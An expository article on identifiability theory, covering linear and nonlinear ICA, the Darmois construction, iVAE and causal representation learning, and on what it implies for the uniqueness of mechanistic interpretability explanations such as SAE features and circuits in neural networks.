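# Identifiability theory and the uniqueness of mechanistic explanations of neural networks

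## What does it mean to identify a hidden variable?

A statistical model is identifiable when different values of its unknown quantities always produce different patterns of observations, so that someone who knew the pattern perfectly could work out the unknowns. Identifiability matters especially for latent variables, which nobody observes directly but which help generate the observations. Factor analysis, for instance, an old statistical method, explains many measurements by a few latent factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the method's classic defect, which is that an analyst can rotate the factors and get quite different values for each of them while fitting the data exactly as well.

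A similar doubt applies to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field often speak of "the" feature that stands for a concept, or "the" circuit behind a behaviour, which implies that there is only one, but the same evidence might also fit a different answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows a term from statistics and calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

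### Features, patches and circuits

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called activations. In a language model, each layer computes one vector for each position in the text. Researchers can read these numbers exactly, but a concept may be spread over many of them, so a common first step is to rewrite each vector in terms that are easier to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for identifying hidden variables in a neural network. It approximates an activation vector h by a product Dz, where the columns of D are directions from a large learned dictionary and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers call the directions, or their coefficients, features, and label each feature by the texts that activate it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and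 Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. With about 131,000 dictionary entries, SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features, so two researchers using different seeds would have produced largely different lists of what the model represents.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with values from elsewhere to see how the output changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applies this method to three small language models answering two-step questions. One question starts from *The Lion King* and leads through its main character, Simba, to the answer Scar. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the one-step question about the main character into the run on the two-step question, all three models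 came to prefer Simba. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. But in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group of selected neurons flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone, judged by which answer the model scored higher.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation graph that researchers think produces a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are the network's components, and its edges carry one component's output to another. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the language model GPT-2 for circuits that finish a sentence like "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty on every edge in it. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Each does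 the task with 100% accuracy when every other edge is set to zero. The penalty pushed the second search away from the first circuit, but the usual criteria of accuracy, completeness and sparsity give no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

### The definition

In the exact sense, a statistical model is a set of probability distributions over possible observations, one for each value of a parameter θ. The parameter can be a single number, or something as large as an unknown function together with the distribution of its inputs. The model is identifiable if

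P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. The first is an ordinary, possibly biased coin that lands heads with probability θ. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the share of heads approaches θ, so equal distributions imply equal parameters and the model is identifiable.

The second coin is a computer simulation. The program draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is about 84% both when μ = 1 and σ = 1 and when μ = 2 and σ = 2. The tosses determine the ratio, but no number of them can distinguish these two settings.

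This partial success is normal, and equivalence classes describe it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, put two parameter values in the same class when they yield the same distribution of observations. For the simulated coin, a class contains all pairs (cμ, cσ) with c greater than zero. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use a definition better suited to theorems. They choose an equivalence relation ~ beforehand and call the model identifiable up to ~ if any two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂ that yield the same distribution satisfy θ₁ ~ θ₂. The data then determine the parameters except for a stated set of transformations. Every model is identifiable up to a relation with large enough classes, so the claim is informative only when the transformations are named.

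### From mild ambiguity to severe

Suppose a person talks while music plays, and two microphones record the mixture. Let s₁ be the speech signal and s₂ the music. The mixing function maps latent variables to observations, here the two sources to the two recordings, and it depends on the room, which the analyst has never seen. The analyst fits a model with two output units, u₁ and u₂, using only the recordings, and would like to write "unit 1 is speech".

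The mildest usual ambiguity is permutation and scaling. Unit 1 might be 3s₁ or −0.5s₂, but either way it carries only one source. An analyst who listens to unit 1 can safely label it, although the speech may appear in unit 2 the next time the analyst fits the model. The recovered units do not support claims about relative loudness. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) calls recovery up to permutation the gold standard, because many later uses do not depend on the numbering. When the mixing is nonlinear, the unknown scale factor usually becomes an unknown invertible function of each variable, so that unit 1 is ψ(s₁). Unit 1 still contains only speech, but doubling it no longer means doubling the speech.

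*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a somewhat weaker result, which recovers blocks of variables without separating the variables within a block. If the music consisted of drums and a guitar, one unit might hold the speech while two others held different blends of drums and guitar. It would still be correct to label unit 1 as speech, but not to label unit 2 as drums. Something similar happens in SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic model with known features and showed that training runs could recover the right subspace while dividing it into individual features differently from seed to seed.

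Recovery up to an invertible linear map, or linear identifiability, allows blending across all the variables. The units could be

u₁ = 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂ and u₂ = 0.2s₁ + 0.8s₂.

Now "unit 1 is speech" is false. No information is lost, since 1.6u₁ − 0.6u₂ equals s₁ exactly, and an analyst with some labelled examples of speech could find that combination. Without labels, the analyst could not distinguish it from the other combinations. The mislabelling also matters when the analyst intervenes on unit 1, because raising u₁ by one and leaving u₂ unchanged raises the implied speech signal by 1.6 and lowers the implied music signal by 0.4. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, where steering a language model along a blended direction may change properties that the person steering it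 meant to leave alone.

The rotation problem of factor analysis is a special case. If the sources s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, then u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. A mixing function that first undoes the rotation produces the same recordings from u₁ and u₂ as the original function produces from s₁ and s₂.

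The most severe case is an arbitrary invertible map. For example, the blend might change with the total volume √(s₁² + s₂²). In quiet moments unit 1 is almost pure speech, but as the volume rises the pair (s₁, s₂) is rotated by a larger and larger angle, until unit 1 is almost pure music. This map is invertible because rotation leaves the total volume unchanged, and the volume determines the angle. An analyst who checked unit 1 only on quiet passages would label it "speech" and be wrong about the rest of the recording. An arbitrary invertible map guarantees only that the two units *together* contain the same information as the two sources, and there may be no linear combination of the units that recovers the speech.

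Which of these ambiguities remain depends on the model's assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a transformation of the latent variables remains possible only if the model allows both a mixing function that compensates for it and the distribution of the transformed variables. A linear mixing function can compensate for any rotation. But if the model requires the latent variables to be independent and non-Gaussian, a rotation that blends them produces a distribution the model doesn't allow, so only permutation and scaling remain. This is the basis of linear independent component analysis (ICA), the standard method for separating mixed signals. Nonlinear ICA allows a nonlinear mixing function, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone then no longer rules out blending.

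Some tasks are possible despite severe ambiguity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable when its result is the same across the whole equivalence class. If speech and music are known only up to a rotation, measuring their total volume gives the same result for every rotation, but muting the speech does not.

### Causal models and interventions

So far the sources have been independent. Suppose instead that the recording is a radio programme in which a device turns the music down whenever the presenter speaks. The loudness of the speech then affects the loudness of the music, and a list of each variable and its distribution leaves out that relation.

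A structural causal model puts it in. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give each variable an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ are the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and Uᵢ is a noise term independent of the other noise terms. Arrows from parents to children form a graph without loops. In the radio example the loudness of speech has only its noise term, and the loudness of music is a function of the speech and of some noise of its own.

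An intervention changes one or more of these assignments and leaves the others as they were. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, as when an engineer cuts the presenter's microphone. A soft intervention alters the function or the noise, as when the engineer makes the device less sensitive. Passive recordings would show that loud speech coincides with quiet music, but this could be because the device turns the music down or because the presenter waits for a quiet bar before talking. Cutting the microphone distinguishes these explanations, because the music would stay up if the device had been lowering it but would still have its quiet bars if the presenter had been waiting for them.

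Causal representation learning aims to recover such variables, and the causal graph connecting them, from low-level observations like pixels or sound. The mildest ambiguity is slightly smaller here than in ICA. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) explains that any reordering of the variables has to preserve the causal graph. A cause therefore cannot be swapped with its effect, though two separate causes of the same effect can still be swapped with each other.

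A neural network fits this framework unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a deterministic causal model in which the activations are variables and the network's arithmetic gives the assignments. Patching an activation is then a hard intervention, which experimenters can perform exactly, unlike interventions on the weather or an economy. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known. It is still an open question which simpler, higher-level account is faithful to those facts.

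Successful interventions do not by themselves identify a hidden variable. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If overwriting some activations changes how often the model refuses, the experimenter can conclude that intervening on them changes refusal under the tested conditions. Calling those activations *the* refusal mechanism is a further claim that requires an argument ruling out the alternatives.

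### Identifiability and estimation

Identifiability depends on the model and the kind of evidence, not on the method used to fit the model. It assumes unlimited data, whereas estimation means getting an answer from finite data with an imperfect algorithm. An identifiable quantity can still be estimated poorly, as happens with only ten tosses of the ordinary coin. For the simulated coin, even a billion tosses cannot determine μ, because μ is not identifiable, although they give an excellent estimate of μ/σ.

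A method can fail even when the problem has a unique answer. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed such a case for time-contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to tell which time segment a sample came from and estimates the latent variables from the features the classifier learns. In theory, this recovers the latent variables in the limit of infinite data. They generated data in which a single variable was enough to identify the segment, and the classifier reached high accuracy without separating the latent variables.

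An explanation can also fail to be unique even when the data are complete. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR has only four possible input combinations, and the network is small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit. Many circuits reproduced the function without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. More data or a better search would not have helped, because nothing was left to test under the criteria in use.

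For networks of ordinary size, it is harder to tell which failure has occurred. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds, which could have happened either because the training objective has many equally good solutions or because the runs stopped short of a single best one. The first problem would require further assumptions or new kinds of evidence, and the second would require better optimisation. Agreement between runs does not prove identifiability either, because two runs can share a bias that leads both to the same member of a large equivalence class.

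There are also two kinds of variable that a method can try to recover. World variables are the factors that generated the data, such as a text's sentiment or topic. The network's own variables are the intermediate quantities that it computes and uses to produce its output. A method may find one kind without the other, because the activations can contain information about a text's topic even if the network does not use it.

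## Why can hidden variables not be recovered from observations alone?

Recovery works in linear ICA. The observations are x = As, where s is a vector of independent sources and A is an invertible matrix, both unknown. Comon proved in 1994 that the observations determine the sources up to permutation and scaling if no source is constant and at most one is Gaussian. The proof uses the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, discussed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021). By this theorem, if two linear combinations of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian.

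### Why Gaussian sources are the exception

In the two-microphone example, the covariance matrix of the recordings contains three distinct numbers (two variances and one covariance), but A has four unknown entries. The three numbers are enough to transform the recordings into two uncorrelated outputs, u₁ and u₂, each with variance one. If the sources also have variance one, the outputs can differ from them only by a rotation through some angle θ, possibly with a reflection.

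Independence has to supply the missing angle. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. With two sources, let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of their densities. If u₁ and u₂ are independent, their joint log density is a function of u₁ plus a function of u₂, so differentiating it once with respect to each gives zero. Writing the sources in terms of the outputs turns this condition into

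sin θ cos θ · (ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)) = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

The equation holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the outputs are the sources up to order and sign. At any other angle, it holds only if the two second derivatives are equal for every combination of s₁ and s₂, which requires both to be the same constant. Only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative. The sources can therefore still be recovered if one of them is Gaussian, but if both are, the equation holds at every angle.

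This is the rotation problem of factor analysis again, and the geometry explains it. Two independent standard Gaussians have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the plane through any angle leaves it unchanged. As Forré (2026) stresses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, this is a real ambiguity and not a weakness of the proofs.

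Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A 45-degree rotation gives u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated, but whenever u₁ equals √2, both sources are +1, so u₂ must be 0. This dependence between u₁ and u₂ shows that the sources have been rotated.

Many algorithms find the correct angle by looking for the least Gaussian outputs, since blends of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables do. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. By a formula in Forré, an equal blend of two uniform sources with the same variance has an excess kurtosis of −0.6, so searching for the largest absolute value recovers the sources. If the sources are Gaussian, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, so the search cannot identify them.

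### The Darmois construction

Nonlinear ICA replaces the mixing matrix of linear ICA with a smooth invertible function, x = f(s), and mixtures of the sources can then be independent too. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their argument builds on a construction that Darmois published in the 1950s.

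The construction has two steps. First, replace x₁ by its cumulative probability,

z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),

which is the share of cases in which the first observation is no larger than this one. Then replace x₂ by its conditional cumulative probability given x₁,

z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

which ranks x₂ only among the cases that have the same x₁.

A growth chart does this with age and height. A child at the 75th percentile is taller than 75% of children of the same age. Since a quarter of children are above the 75th percentile at every age, a child's age gives no information about the percentile. In the same way, z₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of z₁. With more observed variables, the analyst ranks each new one among the cases that have the same values for all the earlier ones.

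These steps never refer to the true sources. Suppose that s₁ is the loudness of the speech and s₂ the loudness of the music, and that they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One microphone picks up the total, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and the other picks up only the music, x₂ = s₂. If the total is below 1, the music is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x₁, which gives

z₁ = x₁²/2 and z₂ = x₂/x₁ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

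With speech at 0.2 and music at 0.6, z₁ is 0.32 and z₂ is 0.75. With speech at 0.1 and music at 0.3, z₂ is still 0.75, although the music is half as loud. When the total loudness is at most 1, z₁ depends only on that total and z₂ is the music's share of it; a mirror-image formula holds for totals above 1. The two outputs are independent and uniform, like the true sources, and inverting the construction gives a mixing function that reproduces the distribution of the recordings exactly.

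Linear ICA would have found the true sources here, because the mixing is linear and uniform variables are not Gaussian. An analyst who allows nonlinear mixing loses that guarantee, even though the true mixing is linear, because the larger class of models also contains the rival explanation.

The rival solution is generally implausible. Since z₁ depends only on x₁, the construction would make the first microphone's signal an independent component in every problem, a conclusion that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) call absurd in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. Starting from x₂ generally gives a different answer. The construction also produces independent outputs when the true sources were *dependent*, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. They distinguish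 finding independent components from finding the sources. In linear ICA with at most one Gaussian source, finding independent components also finds the sources, but in the nonlinear case it may reveal little about them.

Requiring non-Gaussian sources solves the problem in the linear case but not here, because the analyst can transform z₁ and z₂ separately to give them any continuous distributions, including those of the true sources, and they will remain independent.

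### A rotation that depends on the radius

Another counterexample starts from a correct solution and scrambles it with a rotation that grows with the total volume, as in the earlier example of speech and music. Take two independent standard Gaussian sources and rotate each point (s₁, s₂) about the origin by 90 degrees times its distance r from the origin. The point (1, 0) turns through 90 degrees and goes to (0, 1), while (2, 0) turns through 180 degrees and goes to (−2, 0). The point (4, 0) makes a full turn and comes back to where it was. The new first coordinate is

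u₁ = s₁ cos(90°·r) − s₂ sin(90°·r),

a blend that changes with the distance.

The map nevertheless leaves the distribution unchanged. The Gaussian density is constant around the circle of radius 1, and the map rotates that circle rigidly, so the density around it stays constant. The circle of radius 2 rotates further, with the same result. No point moves from one circle to another, so each circle also keeps its share of the probability. In polar coordinates, the angle φ is uniform and independent of r, so for any fixed r the new angle φ + 90°·r is also uniform.

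Call this map a. Since a is invertible, the scrambled sources a(s) with the mixing function f∘a⁻¹ give the same observations as s with f. Here, even an analyst who knows the exact distribution of the sources cannot recover them. Requiring smoother functions does not help either, since replacing r with r² makes the map infinitely differentiable.

The same problem arises with non-Gaussian sources. Gresele and colleagues describe a general method that converts each source separately into a Gaussian using its cumulative probability, applies an ordinary rotation, and converts the result back. The radius-dependent rotation can replace the ordinary one. For two uniform sources, the pair (0.84, 0.5) becomes approximately (1, 0), rotates to (0, 1) and returns as (0.5, 0.84). The pair (0.98, 0.5) becomes approximately (2, 0), rotates to (−2, 0) and returns as (0.02, 0.5), so a value near the top of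 the first source's range ends up near the bottom.

### Disentanglement in theory and practice

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in work on disentanglement. They wanted networks to learn, from unlabelled images, a representation in which each factor of variation, such as an object's colour or position, had its own coordinate. Most methods extended the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that maps an image to a distribution over latent variables and a decoder that maps latent variables back to an image. Training pushes the latent variables towards a simple distribution, usually independent standard Gaussians.

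Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised disentanglement cannot work for arbitrary data. If two or more latent variables are independent and have a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The radius-dependent rotation is one such map. Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to latent variables z. If f is one of these maps, the same images could have come from the variables f(z), and the representation is completely entangled with respect to f(z). The images alone do not determine whether z or f(z) generated them.

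The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, so the methods might still have worked on actual images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training 12,600 models with the same network architecture, one for each combination of six VAE-based methods, six regularisation strengths, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds. They used the known true factors behind the images to score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

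The choice of training objective mattered less than users of these methods had supposed, explaining on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with poor settings could outscore one with good settings if it had a better seed. With most of the methods, stronger regularisation made the latent variables sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended, but this did not reliably produce good disentanglement.

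Users without labels also had no dependable way to pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues took settings that had scored well on one data set and measure, then applied them to a different data set and measure with a new seed. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in only 54.9% of trials. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure and not by another.

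These results fit the theorem, which needs no experimental confirmation, and imperfect optimisation could have produced some of the spread between seeds. The experiment also shows that the built-in preferences of these particular networks did not reliably make up for the missing information on these fairly simple images.

### Remixing an autoencoder

A plain autoencoder constrains its latent variables even less than a VAE. Its encoder e turns an input x into a code, its decoder d turns the code back into an approximation of x, and training minimises the average reconstruction error

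L = E‖x − d(e(x))‖².

Now insert any invertible map m after the encoder and undo it before the decoder. The new encoder is m∘e, the new decoder is d∘m⁻¹, and

d(m⁻¹(m(e(x)))) = d(e(x)).

If an invertible map m is applied to an autoencoder's codes and the decoder first undoes m, every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the reconstruction loss. For instance, m could send the code (a, b) to (a + b³, b). An input with the code (2, 1) would then have the code (3, 1), and the new decoder would subtract b³ = 1 from the first coordinate before applying the old decoder. In nonlinear ICA, an alternative solution must at least keep the latent variables independent, but here m need not preserve any property of the distribution of the codes.

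A decoder of limited size may be unable to absorb m⁻¹ exactly, and training may favour some codes over others. The architecture or the training procedure then determines which code is learned, rather than the reconstruction loss. A penalty on the code, such as an SAE's sparsity penalty, can also select among codes that reconstruct the data equally well.

Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest thinking of a standard VAE as a nonlinear version of principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. Such a model may find the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie, but the individual coordinates on that surface are not guaranteed to mean anything.

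### Where the impossibility stops

These counterexamples work only if the model allows the rival mixing function, such as f∘a⁻¹, and a restriction on the model can exclude it. Suppose the analyst knows that the true mixing function preserves angles. The radius-dependent rotation does not preserve them, because it turns outer circles further than inner ones. At the point (1, 0), it changes the right angle between the radius and the circle to about 32 degrees. The rival mixing function, which has to undo this rotation, would also distort angles, so the analyst could reject it.

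The 1999 paper contained a positive result, which Hyvärinen describes on his *Publications* page as an identifiable version of the problem, obtained by "strongly restricting the nonlinearity". The Darmois construction also assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, which is false of most sound recordings. Adding a restriction or an extra kind of data may therefore make the hidden variables recoverable. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, list many such additions that restore some form of uniqueness, including temporal structure, interventions and sparsity in the mixing function.

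The impossibility result applies most directly to a researcher who tries to recover the world variables behind a trained network's activations from a large sample of those activations alone. Joshi and colleagues cite it for this reason when they warn that readable SAE features need not be unique. But researchers can usually also inspect the weights and intervene on the activations, which gives them evidence that the distribution of x does not contain. Whether this extra evidence is enough depends on what else they leave unconstrained. For example, a similar problem arises when they search for an algorithm inside a network using an unrestricted alignment map, an invertible function that translates activations into the coordinates where they look for the algorithm's variables.

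## Which extra data or structure makes hidden variables recoverable?

One remedy is to observe another variable, u, with each data point. Suppose the mixture of speech and music is a long broadcast, and the analyst knows the hour, u, that each sample comes from. The loudness of the two sources changes from hour to hour, but the room and the microphones stay the same. Any rival explanation must therefore use the same mixing function to fit the data from every hour.

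The radius-dependent rotation often fails this test. It keeps Gaussian sources independent if they have equal variance, but in an hour when the music is louder than the speech, their joint density varies around each circle, so the rotated sources are no longer independent.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a model they call the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). The observations are x = f(z) + ε, where z contains n latent variables and ε is independent noise. The mixing function f can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that it never sends two values of z to the same point. Once u is known, the latent variables must be independent, and each must have a distribution of the form

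p(zᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)), with j running from 1 to k.

This is an exponential family. The sufficient statistics Tᵢⱼ and the factor Qᵢ are the same for every u. Only the weights λᵢⱼ(u) change, along with Zᵢ(u), which keeps the total probability at one. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has k = 2, with statistics z and z². If its mean is always zero, k = 1 is enough, with statistic z² and weight −1/(2σ²).

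The main condition is that u changes the latent variables in enough different ways. The vector λ(u) contains nk weights, and the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u, from u₀ to uₙₖ, such that the nk differences λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. Equivalently, the square matrix L with these differences as its columns must be invertible.

For two zero-mean Gaussian sources, nk is 2, so three hours can be enough. For example, if the values of 1/σ² for speech and music are (1, 1) in the first hour, (2, 1) in the second and (1, 3) in the third, the changes from the first hour are proportional to (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are linearly independent. If the values were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both changes would lie along the same line. The sources would then have equal variances in every hour, so the radius-dependent rotation would always preserve their joint distribution, and more hours with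 equal variances would not help.

### Why the proof works

Take two models that give the same distribution of x for every u, and mark the second model's quantities with a tilde. The noise blurs the two noise-free distributions in the same way, so under a mild condition on the noise, those distributions must also be equal. Let z and z̃ be the latent values that the models assign to the same noise-free x. In the first model,

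log p(x | u) = log |J(x)| + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − Σᵢ log Zᵢ(u) + λ(u)·T(z).

The term |J(x)| measures how the inverse of f stretches or compresses volume near x. It may be very complicated, but it does not depend on u. Subtracting the log density at u₀ from the log density at uₗ therefore removes it, along with the Q terms:

log p(x | uₗ) − log p(x | u₀) = (λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀))·T(z) + a constant.

The second model must give the same difference. Writing this equality for all nk values of l produces a linear system,

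LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b.

Since L is invertible, the system has the solution

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

and a further argument shows that A is invertible too. The arbitrary nonlinear ambiguity has shrunk to a linear blend of the sufficient statistics.

For the two zero-mean Gaussians, the first row of this equation is

z₁² = a z̃₁² + b z̃₂² + c,

where a, b and c are now single numbers. The left side reaches its minimum, zero, along the entire line z₁ = 0. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at only one point, and if either were negative, it would have no minimum. One of them must therefore be zero. If it is b, then c is zero as well and z₁ = ±√a z̃₁, so only permutation and scaling remain.

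Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, given some smoothness, the variables also separate in general when k is at least 2, or when k is 1 and the statistics are not monotonic. The latent variables are then known up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one separately.

The separation fails when the sources are Gaussian and u changes only their means. The statistic is then z itself, which is monotonic. An analyst can rotate the sources and their hourly means together, and let the mixing function undo the rotation. This leaves the recordings unchanged, so the guarantee is only linear identifiability.

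In a simulation with five sources and 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, the iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient above 95%. This score is the average correlation between the recovered variables and the true variables they are paired with. A standard VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the sources well. The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. The theorem therefore does not cover text treated as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

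### When time supplies the extra variable

Hyvärinen and Morioka used time in this way in 2016. In their time-contrastive learning, u is the time segment that a classifier learns to recognise. For an ideal classifier, the log-odds between two segments equal the difference in log density from the proof, up to a constant, so training the classifier estimates this difference without computing each density and subtracting.

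This method needs the distribution of the sources to change between segments. A year later, Hyvärinen and Morioka studied sources whose distribution stays the same but whose present values depend on their past. Earlier observations can then serve as u.

Temporal dependence does not always make sources recoverable. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources have variance one, and each equals a fraction of its previous value (ρ₁ for the first, ρ₂ for the second) plus noise of constant variance. The past then shifts only the mean of each source's current value, which is the unfavourable case for the iVAE theorem. The analyst can still resolve the remaining mixture if ρ₁ and ρ₂ differ. A 45-degree rotation, for example, produces a covariance of (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2 between one output now and the other output one step earlier, which reveals the rotation. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal, the rotated signals are as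 independent as the originals at every time lag, so the analyst could not separate the sources even with an infinitely long recording.

### Restricting how the variables act

An analyst can also assume that the mechanisms connecting the variables are sparse, as Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) did. In their model, earlier latent variables and observed actions influence later latent variables, and each affects only a few of them. With enough variation, each recovered variable is at most a linear blend of the true ones, much as in the iVAE theorem. The analyst then chooses the model with the fewest causal links, which favours unblended variables because a blended variable usually needs the links of all the variables in it.

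If the pattern of links distinguishes the variables, the method is guaranteed to recover them up to permutation and a separate transformation of each. For example, if one action affects z₁ and z₂ and another affects z₁ and z₃, only z₁ responds to both. The method fails if z₂ responds to everything that affects z₁ and influences everything that z₁ influences, because mixing z₂ into z₁ then adds no links.

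Other restrictions apply to the mixing function and its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ. Each column lists the effects of one latent variable zⱼ on all the observed variables xᵢ. Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires the columns to be orthogonal at every point.

This rules out the Darmois construction whenever the two observations are dependent. In that construction, x₁ depends only on z₁, so the second column has a zero in its first row. The columns can then be orthogonal only if x₂ does not depend on z₁, which would make x₁ and x₂ independent.

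Nguyen and Fu (2025) say in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* that the known guarantee for independent mechanism analysis is only local, so it excludes alternatives close to the true solution but perhaps not distant ones. Independent mechanism analysis also does not solve the rotation problem for two standard Gaussian sources, because an orthogonal mixing matrix stays orthogonal after a rotation. Its assumption that the mixing columns are orthogonal can also be unrealistic. If speech and music both reach two microphones with positive strength, every term in the dot product of the two columns is positive, so the columns cannot be orthogonal.

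Kivva and colleagues (2022) showed that the analyst need not observe u if the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and f is piecewise affine, meaning that each piece is a linear map plus a constant shift. Many neural networks compute functions of this kind. On one piece, the data have the density of a Gaussian mixture, and the values of such a density in a small region determine it everywhere. If f is also continuous and one-to-one, the latent variables are determined up to an affine map.

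Separating the individual variables also requires that they be independent within each Gaussian and that each variable's variance change by a different factor between two of the Gaussians. The variables are then determined up to permutation, scaling and shifts. If the mixture has only one Gaussian, the result does not rule out rotations.

Hidden variables can be recovered with almost no assumptions about their distribution. Matthes and colleagues define factors, each of which may contain several variables, by their effects on the observations, so the factors can be statistically dependent. In the simplest version of this mechanistic independence, no two factors affect the same observed variable, as when each object in an image controls its own pixels. A learned representation with the same property then recovers the factors up to permutation and an invertible transformation of each factor.

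Each factor must also be irreducible, meaning it does not split into parts that affect separate observations. Suppose instead that one factor consists of two lamps that light different pixels, and another is a third lamp. A learned representation could then group the first lamp with the third and leave the second on its own, and its factors would still affect separate pixels.

A weaker version lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, provided that each also affects some pixels that the other doesn't. The learned Jacobian must then have no more nonzero entries than the true one, and the effects of blended variables must not cancel. This version excludes a scene in which the lighting changes every pixel and one object's colour changes only a few.

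Nguyen and Fu require the latent variables' effects on different observations to be diverse, but don't require sparse effects or independent variables. Roughly, each latent variable must strongly increase one observation and strongly decrease another. More exactly, treat each row of the Jacobian as a point. At every z, these points must lie inside a weighted L₁ ball (a diamond-shaped region) and spread out far enough to enclose the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the ball. A further condition fixes where the ellipsoid touches the boundary of the region the points enclose.

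The analyst then looks for a model that reconstructs the data and maximizes the volume spanned by the Jacobian's columns, with a limit on the size of each row. Nguyen and Fu prove that, under these conditions, the latent variables and the mixing function are recoverable up to mild ambiguities. The condition requires at least two observed variables per latent variable, which excludes two sources recorded by two microphones. A network layer with 768 activations could satisfy it for at most 384 latent variables.

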